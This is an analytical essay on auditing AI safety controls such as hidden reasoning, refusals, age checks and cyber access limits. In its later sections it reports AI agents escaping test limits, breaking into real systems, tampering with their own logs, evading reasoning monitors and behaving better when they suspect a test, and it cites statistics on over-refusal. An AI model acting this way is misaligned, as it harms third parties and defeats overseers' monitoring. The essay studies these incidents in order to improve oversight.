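OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives a safety argument for hiding the model's reasoning from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see, so it hid the text. This is a fair argument for hiding the reasoning from the public, but not from an outside inspector. OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage"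 as a factor in the decision, so the control had mixed purposes from the start.

Anthropic at first made the opposite choice. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that users could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning "in raw form", which would help them check its answers. Anthropic worried that attackers could use the text to get around its safeguards and, more speculatively, that models might learn to hide thoughts they expected people to read. It encrypted passages on subjects such as dangerous weapons, but expected to do so rarely. Because Anthropic released the display as a research preview, it made no promise to keep it.

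By late 2026 Anthropic had stopped showing any raw reasoning. Its developer guide, *Thinking*, says that a second model summarises the reasoning, and that developers using newer models get the summary only if they ask for it. They pay for all of the hidden text either way. OpenAI also charges for reasoning it does not show, and its *Reasoning models* says that customers may have to verify their organisation before they can see summaries from the latest models.

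The stated risk has also changed. Both companies now emphasise distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when rivals do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

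The safety case against distillation is that the copied model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument. But Anthropic also objects that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and that it undermines American export controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* likewise warns that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model.

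How much the control improves safety depends on what the rival would have built anyway. If DeepSeek would have reached the same ability six months later, also without Claude's safeguards, hiding the reasoning delays it by six months. That delay could be valuable if people use it to prepare, but a company that cared only about its market share would want it too.

#### From new customers to all customers

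Anthropic has since tightened its protection of the reasoning. Developers receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a policy that stops developers from changing the earlier conversation and sending the old reasoning back with it. The policy first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, but on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

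Anthropic accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one. They can still edit if they let the system discard the affected reasoning, but they may then have to pay for much more text. Anthropic first applied the rule to new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. Extending it to older accounts therefore restricts customers who, as a group, pose less risk, although the newest models may also be more worth copying.

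The defences seem to work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut distillers' harvest of data by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts in OpenAI's tests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned coding and defensive security better from exact reasoning than from summaries. This supports hiding the exact text, whether the aim is to protect the public or the company's lead. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents distillation as a safety and national security issue.

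O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following orders. A summary may omit the first sign of trouble. Users lose less if the reasoning is unreliable, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that models very often rely on factors that don't appear in it. Even so, when the developer hides the reasoning, almost no one else can check it.

Concealment may be spreading to other text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI's coding tool had begun encrypting the instructions one agent sends to another, so developers could not read how their own agents divided up the work. OpenAI later made the instructions readable again for one model but kept the encryption for two larger ones, and gave no reason. Some developers suspected OpenAI was trying to stop distillation, though The Decoder thought privacy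 could be a simpler explanation.

Hiding a model's reasoning therefore clearly serves more than one purpose, and Anthropic has plainly widened this control since 2025. The expansion may still be proportionate to the risk, because Anthropic's evidence of copying grew over the same period. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, and neither has set a date or condition for showing the reasoning again.

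### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm, and people try to trick the models into complying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests that use such tricks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Refusals also spare developers bad publicity and complaints, so developers have a reason to make models refuse too much.

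Yet the developers' own figures suggest that over-refusal has become less common. XSTest, a set of test questions published in 2023, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o failed to comply with 7.6 per cent of them and the newer o1-preview with 2.4 per cent. On OpenAI's own set of harmless edge cases, the failure rate fell less, from 9 to 7 per cent. Safe responses to difficult harmful prompts rose from 71 to 93 per cent between the same two models, so a model can become stricter with dangerous requests while answering more harmless ones.

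When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it announced that the model made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filters designed mainly to block help with weapons raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a redesigned system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would still block 500,000 of them, though some of those blocks would be justified.

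These tests use different questions, and the companies ran most of them on their own products, so the results can't be combined into a single trend. But they don't support the idea that refusals in general have been broadening.

Some newer refusals protect the company as well as the public. Anthropic explains that on several recent models, a request that tries to draw out Claude's internal reasoning in its answer may be refused under a category called "reasoning_extraction". Someone trying to copy Claude might make such a request, but so might an engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file. Anthropic directs developers to summaries of the reasoning instead. These refusals serve the same mix of purposes as hiding the reasoning, and it is unclear how many harmless requests they block. Like other refusals, they have no end date, though AI developers can revise them with each new model.

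### Switching users to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon begin moving some ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* gives the example of conversations that show "signs of acute distress", where it expected a reasoning model to respond more helpfully.

The risk was real. Earlier that year, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model so flattering it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI also had its own interests to protect, since the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued it in August.

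By the end of September, the description was broader. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when conversations "touch on sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared this to sending hard questions to a reasoning model and said each switch applied only to an individual message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but it did not otherwise notify them of a switch.

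The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one user's technical review found the system often redirected harmless emotional or personal prompts. Questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch. OpenAI might have wanted to handle those questions with extra care because some users had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, but a person can ask whether a chatbot is conscious without being distressed. Most people who were switched unnecessarily would not have known to complain.

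Of the five controls, this one comes closest to demonstrated drift, because its stated trigger broadened and there is some evidence that harmless messages set it off. But the first announcement already mentioned "some sensitive conversations", with acute distress as an example, so Turley may have been describing the original plan more loosely. The two statements came only weeks apart, while OpenAI was still testing the system. One user's review can't establish how often the system made mistakes or whether OpenAI later corrected them.

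#### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI also restricts accounts that it thinks belong to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. The system's prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. If it predicts that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings, which may limit graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that encourages unhealthy dieting.

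Protecting children is a strong reason for such limits, but OpenAI had a second purpose. It said age prediction would also let it "treat adults like adults", as quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*. Identifying children reliably makes it easier to sell adult features to everyone else. When the system launched in January 2026, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with mature content and had just announced advertising for some American users, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*.

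This second purpose could make the control less restrictive. Without age prediction, OpenAI might have to apply the teenage limits to all users. OpenAI also shows no advertisements on accounts it places in the teenage group, so it loses money when it wrongly places an adult there.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT put adults on the teenage settings by mistake, and that they had to give more personal information to remove them. They prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI. Once they have verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

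Unlike the other controls, age prediction gives the individual a way out. An adult can end the restriction by proving they are an adult, much as a nursing-home resident should lose the lap belt once it is clear that no medical symptom requires it. The programme itself has no end date. OpenAI says its predictions are imperfect and may change over time, so an account can move into the teenage group after years of adult use. This source of errors is documented, but there is no evidence that the errors have become more common.

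### Access to models that can hack

Restricting access to models with strong hacking skills is the control best supported by evidence of risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

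Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer itself. These are OpenAI's own results, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product, unless it hopes the danger will make the product look powerful.

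At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access later through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* argues that defenders need strong tools before attackers get them, so OpenAI grants access in tiers according to trust, mission need and defensive impact. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* adds that the company may also send a prompt to a safer or less capable model when it suspects misuse.

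OpenAI probably benefits from this arrangement too. Deciding which organisations get a scarce and valuable tool should strengthen its ties with governments and large security firms. Those firms gain an advantage over smaller competitors and independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove they can be trusted. But this is an inference from how the programme works. Although OpenAI cited commercial advantage when explaining hidden reasoning in 2024, it does not cite it in its case for restricting Astra.

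OpenAI expected the restrictions to hinder users more at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's developer interface would stop. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk would face refusals on more subjects.

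None of this amounts to drift so far. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February 2026, when it first treated a model as highly capable in this field, but the models' abilities had grown too. The control would become harder to justify if similar abilities were freely available elsewhere, because it would then burden defenders without holding back many attackers. OpenAI has said it will widen access and recalibrate the safeguards, but it has set no deadline for either.

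### Political content in China's safety standards

China's government openly treats political control as part of AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to group the two together. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Their stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest.

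A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, and the first group combines terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity with subversion and damage to the nation's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Before launching a service, a provider must draw up at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, then test the model on a random sample of at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

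The same tests limit over-refusal. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a random sample. The full set must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The model has to give answers the authorities accept, which may be a more effective form of control than refusal.

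Chinese officials can argue that a chatbot reaching millions of people should follow the same rules as other media, and that generated rumours could cause panic or violence. That concern is reasonable when it is about incitement and fraud. But criticism of a government does not injure anyone the way an attack on a hospital's computers does, and banning it mainly benefits the ruling party.

The rules may also be shaping how Chinese companies build their models. Anthropic says accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls against China, so its account warrants some caution.

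China's standards are the clearest example of controls with mixed purposes, but they did not acquire them through drift. Chinese rules for internet services had already banned subversive content in 2000, and the government openly extended that ban to AI. The final version of the Interim Measures was narrower than the draft because it excluded systems not offered to the public. The measures have no expiry date, despite their name. As with hospitals that always regarded seclusion as a way of setting limits, a critic has to object to the rule itself rather than to a change in its purpose.

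### When competition and haste weaken controls

Several developers have also loosened their safety commitments, as one would expect when a control costs them sales and mostly protects outsiders. The clearest evidence is in their published safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework tracked and left it to other policies. A company might sensibly drop a precaution that its rivals have made useless, but if every developer adopts such a clause,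 the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic narrowed the stricter security rules in its own policy in May 2025, days before it released a model under them. Its security measures no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access to its systems. The original standard may have been unrealistic, but the timing suggests that Anthropic changed it because the company could not meet it by the release date.

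Anthropic's next change to its policy was much larger. In February 2025, it said the policy "commits us not to train or deploy models" without appropriate safety measures in place. A year later, a new version dropped the promise to stop training if Anthropic could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap instead, but reporting a risk does not contain it. Anthropic's argument may be right, but it openly makes the company's caution depend on its competitors' caution.

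Rushing a release can also delay the safety evidence that outsiders need. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety document until weeks later.

These gaps matter in practice because AI agents have bypassed restrictions that their developers placed on them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time of the attack would have prevented it. If so, the company already had a suitable control and had not applied it to the agents that needed it. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

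OpenAI made a real sacrifice by being cautious, which is evidence that a framework can still slow a company down. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI replied that the evasion appeared mostly when testers told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. That may have been a good enough reason to release it. Still, in 2024 OpenAI had justified hiding the reasoning from users on the grounds that it could monitor that reasoning itself. It was now releasing a more dangerous model with weaker monitoring, and users could not read the reasoning. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI released Astra because of commercial pressure.

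### The five controls compared

| Control | Stated risk and evidence | Who else benefits | Mixed purposes? | Widened beyond its risk? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Unsafe text and copied models; company reports of mass copying | Developers, who keep rivals behind | Yes, stated by OpenAI in 2024 | Widened at Anthropic, but the reported risk grew too | None |
| Refusals | Help with serious harm; tests of attempts to evade safeguards | Developers, who avoid scandal and copying | Yes, for requests to reveal reasoning | Not shown; over-refusal seems to have fallen | None |
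| Model switching and age checks | Distress and harm to minors; GPT-4o's affirmation of destructive emotions | OpenAI, through less legal exposure and new adult products | Yes, for age checks | Possibly, for switching; not shown for age checks | None, but adults can prove their age |
| Limited access to cyber abilities | Automated attacks; strong results in OpenAI's tests | OpenAI and the defenders it selects | Only inferred | Not shown; broader at launch than OpenAI intended | None; OpenAI plans to widen access |
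| China's generative AI standards | Threats to national security and the public, including political content | The ruling party | Yes, by design | Not shown; political content was included from the start | None |

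## What should an audit of AI controls measure?

An audit should estimate how often a developer uses a control when there is no real danger, and how often a real danger gets through. It needs both measures because a company could reduce needless restrictions by dropping its safeguards, or reduce missed dangers by refusing everything. The audit should also measure how long restrictions outlast the danger. Pennsylvania's hospitals cut the time patients spent restrained far more than the number of episodes, so a count of episodes would have missed most of the excess restraint.

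The design proposed below is based on the psychiatric evidence. Nobody knows how well it would work for AI, so a developer should try it on one or two controls first.

### What to write down first

Suppose a company's AI agent writes software and often installs packages, which are code that other people have published. A few packages are malicious, so the company blocks installations that look suspicious. Before anyone can audit this control, the company has to record what the control is for and when it should end.

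| Item | Entry for the package block | What went wrong without it in psychiatry |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying risk | The package is unknown or altered, and could run harmful code | Hanwell's attendants strapped a woman down for being troublesome |
| Least restrictive alternative | Try the package on an isolated computer, and block it only if that is impossible | The State Hospital locked patients in when extra nurses would have been enough |
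| Owner | A named manager, who answers for needless blocks as well as missed packages | Staff could expect more blame for an injury than for a needless restraint |
| Expiry date | 90 days after approval | A nursing-home resident's lap belt stayed on from breakfast through the afternoon |
| Release condition | In isolated tests, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the packages it blocks prove harmful | Patients on Ward 10A had no way to show that they had calmed down |

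The definition of the qualifying risk has to be narrow enough for a stranger to apply. An entry such as "misuse" would fail, as "behavior management" did in the US hospital rule, because both terms could cover almost anything.

Some controls also have a commercial purpose. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning partly to protect its competitive lead, and a company may be entitled to do that. But the company should record the commercial purpose separately, so that reviewers can judge whether the safety reason alone would justify the control.

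Expiry dates need more care for AI controls than for hospital restraint. When a restraint order runs out, US hospital staff need a new one to continue. If an AI control lapsed in the same way, an attacker might get in because a manager was on holiday and hadn't renewed it. A control against a severe danger should therefore stay on after its expiry date, but someone more senior than its owner should then decide whether to keep it and, if so, publish the reason. Controls against minor harms can lapse.

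### Who writes the log

An audit of AI controls should draw on more than one source, such as the system's own log and users' complaints, because a second set of records sharply changed the result of the Dutch seclusion study. The system should automatically log each time a control acts, and store the log where the team that runs the control can't edit it.

The AI agent must not be able to edit the log. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs.

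Each log entry should include what happened before the control acted, because an agent might start looking for a way around a control only after being blocked. The log must also include a sample of cases in which no control acted, because reviewers need those cases to find dangers the controls missed.

Some controls, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, are always in force, so there are no individual uses to log. For these standing controls, a company can instead count the tasks that the restriction affected and the agent's attempts to get past it.

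A log like this would contain private conversations and customers' code. Auditors could work from copies with the names removed and delete the copies afterwards. Managers might still be tempted to use such a detailed record for other things, such as checking on employees, so the original log needs an expiry date too.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose the system blocks 10,000 installations a month and allows 200,000. The auditor draws 400 of each at random and shuffles them together. Two reviewers read each case up to the moment of the decision and judge whether the written risk was present. They don't see what the system decided or how the company explained it, because a reviewer who knows that the system blocked a package may look for reasons why it was right.

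The reviewers find that 60 of the 400 blocks had no qualifying reason. In some of these, staff had already checked the package. In others, the system blocked it because its licence would have needed a lawyer's attention, which saves the company trouble but has nothing to do with harmful code. The share of needless blocks is 15 per cent, and the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

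Across all 10,000 blocks, that means about 1,500 needless ones a month, give or take 350.

Of the 400 installations that the system allowed, 4 (1 per cent) should have been blocked. With so few cases, the range for the true rate is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. At 200,000 installations a month, a rate of 1 per cent means 2,000 should have been blocked, though the true number could be as low as 500 or as high as 5,000.

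This company's control seems to miss at least as many dangerous packages as it needlessly blocks, and a missed one is likely to do more damage. An auditor who had read only the blocks would not have seen the misses, and would probably have told the company to loosen the control. The company should stop blocking packages its staff have already checked, and spend the time saved on the dangerous ones that get through.

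The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they wrongly fault 5 per cent of justified blocks and overlook 10 per cent of needless ones, a true rate of about 12 per cent would be measured as 15 per cent. The auditor can estimate these errors by slipping in some cases where the right answer is already known. Some cases will contain too little information to judge. If 20 of the 400 blocks were unclear, in addition to the 60 judged needless, the auditor should report a range of 15 to 20 per cent before adding the margin of error. If unclear cases were left out, a company could benefit from keeping poor records.

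A large developer can afford all this. At ten minutes a case, two reviewers each reading 800 cases a month would need about 270 hours in total, less than two full-time jobs. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases.

#### Dangers too rare to sample

Random sampling finds common mistakes but often misses rare disasters. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 400 clean cases, the limit is 0.75 per cent, or up to 1,500 of the 200,000 allowed installations. The auditor therefore also needs to search specifically for the worst cases.

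Anthropic ran a search like this in 2026, looking through records of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It later learned that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

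The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is too small a number to judge it by. An outside auditor could test it much more thoroughly by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and reading a random sample of the 98 per cent that the first pass set aside. It would also help to have something other than Claude do part of the second pass, since a model may judge other models in its family too leniently.

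### Duration, renewals and substitution

Many AI restrictions apply to a particular user or agent. For example, a company might limit an account after a request that looks like an attempt to build a weapon. The audit should measure the time between the last sign of risk and the end of the restriction. It should report the slowest tenth as well as the median, because a typical account may get its access back in a day while a few wait for months. The figures must also include restrictions that are still in place, or they will leave out the longest ones.

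This measure works less well for restrictions on what a model can do, because a model's ability to break into computers doesn't fade as a patient's agitation does. For these restrictions, auditors should start counting the time when the restriction stops making much difference, perhaps because anyone can download a model with the same skills.

The auditor should count how many times in a row the company has renewed a control and how many of those renewals cited new evidence. With a 90-day limit, eight renewals on the same evidence would mean nobody had rechecked the danger for two years. A US hospital doctor can renew a restraint order by telephone, and a manager could renew an AI control just as casually.

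An auditor can detect the substitution of one control for another only by counting both. Suppose a chatbot's refusals fall from 10,000 to 6,000 a day after complaints, while the number of messages that the company silently passes to a stricter model rises from 2,000 to 5,000. A report on refusals alone would show a 40 per cent fall, but the total for both controls would have fallen only from 12,000 to 11,000. The change may still be good, because a cautious answer is often better than none. In Baden-Württemberg, a similar shift from straps to locked rooms was visible because the registry counted both.

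### Anthropic's internet cut-off

In October 2026 Anthropic stopped giving its models live web access in its internal tests (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This control is a good one to try the audit on because it is recent and its trigger is well documented.

The immediate reason was a set of actions by Claude that Anthropic had not intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little harm and were much less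 serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

Those break-ins are a stronger reason for the cut-off. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

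So there was a real danger, but anyone writing a record of the cut-off would have to specify which danger it is meant to prevent. Anthropic could perhaps keep web access for tests that don't involve hacking if hacking is the only concern. If the cut-off is meant to prevent any unwanted action on a real website, it has to cover nearly all tests, but the harm it prevents is usually much smaller.

Anthropic could use milder alternatives, such as giving its models saved copies of web pages or letting them read a list of approved sites without sending anything. Read-only access would have stopped the form, though perhaps not the commands, since a model can sometimes exploit a faulty server just by requesting a page. Anthropic had also already built a tool that watches tests as they run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks attempts to escape a test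 environment, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its live blocking monitors on the earlier break-ins, they reliably caught the behaviour. An auditor would want to know why that was not enough for the milder actions in October. Perhaps it was because shortening a link looks much less alarming than breaking into a database.

Cutting off internet access may also make tests underestimate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

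Anthropic's report also covers unintended actions Claude took during ordinary use by staff, but the cut-off applies only to evaluations. This may be reasonable, since employees need the web for their work and can watch what the model does. But these tasks are the obvious place to look for a missing control, so the auditor should draw part of the uncontrolled sample from them.

#### What would justify ending it?

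The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) writes in *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* that Anthropic said it could not yet trust its security and monitoring to catch such behaviour reliably. If this second-hand account is right, reliable monitoring is the cut-off's implied release condition.

An outsider can't check whether a monitor is "reliable" unless the word is defined by a number. Anthropic could plant attempts at forbidden actions in tests on a saved copy of the web. If the monitor stopped all 300 of 300 planted attempts, its true miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent. If models also tried something forbidden in 1 task out of 100, at most about 1 task in 10,000 would end in a forbidden action that the monitor missed. Anthropic could decide in advance whether that was good enough for low-stakes tests.

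It is unclear whether Anthropic has set a figure like this or a date for reviewing the cut-off. It plans to publish more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, which would be a natural place for both. The cut-off is less than two months old, far too recent to have drifted. But unless Anthropic now writes down the conditions for ending it, a later auditor will find it hard to tell whether it has drifted.

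AISI was more specific after its own incident in July, when agents acted against real people during a hacking test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tightening internet access, monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidering how it designed them. By 1 October it had made the changes and was able to resume most testing. Anyone could follow this process. However, the conditions describe work AISI had to do, so it could meet them all while the remaining risk was still too high. A condition about results, such as a maximum miss rate, would be harder to meet without reducing the risk.

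### When nothing has gone wrong

If Anthropic's tests cause no trouble on the live web for the next year, that won't show that the cut-off is unnecessary, because it is meant to prevent trouble. Any audit that treats a year without trouble as a reason to remove a control would remove the controls that work best.

Attempts show whether a danger is still there better than incidents do, because a well-designed block records every time an agent runs into it without letting anything through. Occasionally there is also evidence of what happens without a control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the task in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 35 per cent. The model was trying to break into a simulated network with its usual hacking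 safeguards turned off, so we can infer little from the rate about an agent booking a hotel. But it is strong evidence that unrestricted internet access was dangerous in that kind of test.

Attempts to get around a control can also fall while the control is still needed. An agent that learned during training that a route is closed may stop trying it, then start again when the route opens. The only direct way to find out whether a control is still needed is to loosen it and watch what happens, as nursing homes do when they lower the dose of a sedating drug.

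Developers can do this in stages. They might first leave the control on and record which of its decisions a looser version would have changed. They could then apply the looser version to a random 1 per cent of cases, with a stopping rule agreed in advance, and expand its use if that goes well. Because those cases are chosen at random, the rest serve as a comparison group, which most hospital programmes lacked.

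How far a developer can test a control by withholding it depends on the stakes. Suppose a control does users 2 units of harm each time it acts, through delay and lost work, and the incident it prevents would do 1,000 units. The control is worthwhile only if the risk of an incident is above 1 in 500. After 3,000 cases without the control and no incident, the developer can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and can drop the control. If an incident would instead do 10 million units of harm, the control is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 5 million, and the developer would need 15 million cases without an incident to rule out a risk that high. The test might cause the disaster long before then. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm, which is reasonable for a crashed program but not for a stolen password.

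When a danger is severe, then, developers should not loosen a control just to see what happens. AISI (2026) argues that, in its own tests, the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. An auditor can still ask whether a less burdensome measure would protect as well, and whether the control has spread to cases where that danger doesn't arise.

This exception is weak because almost any company can describe its favourite restriction as protection against catastrophe. A developer that claims the exception should have to explain how the disaster would happen and which step the control interrupts. It could easily justify blocking an agent from the network that runs a power station, but would need a much longer argument for hiding a model's reasoning from a paying customer.

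### Models that suspect a test

Developers often rely on tests to justify or relax a control, and those tests are becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

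In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, much as ward staff may behave better while an inspector is watching. Its test results could therefore make a control look less necessary than it is.

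However, a model that suspects a test doesn't always behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a developer had promised to lift a restriction once cheating fell below 10 per cent, Fable 5.2 would have passed only with the extra line.

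Developers publish little about the size of this effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

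The effect could go either way, because a model that thinks its environment is simulated may also be more reckless. In a simulation of its break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have held back in a real one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

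A model's remark that "this is only a simulation" is a poor reason to dismiss what it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. An auditor should go further and treat bad behaviour in a test as a good reason to keep a control, but good behaviour as only a weak reason to remove one, especially if the model suspected a test.

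Release conditions should therefore depend partly on the agent's real work. A random sample from the log is useful because the agent doesn't know which of its tasks a reviewer will read. Developers can also run the same test with and without a cue that it is a test, and use the worse result.

#### What the log may miss

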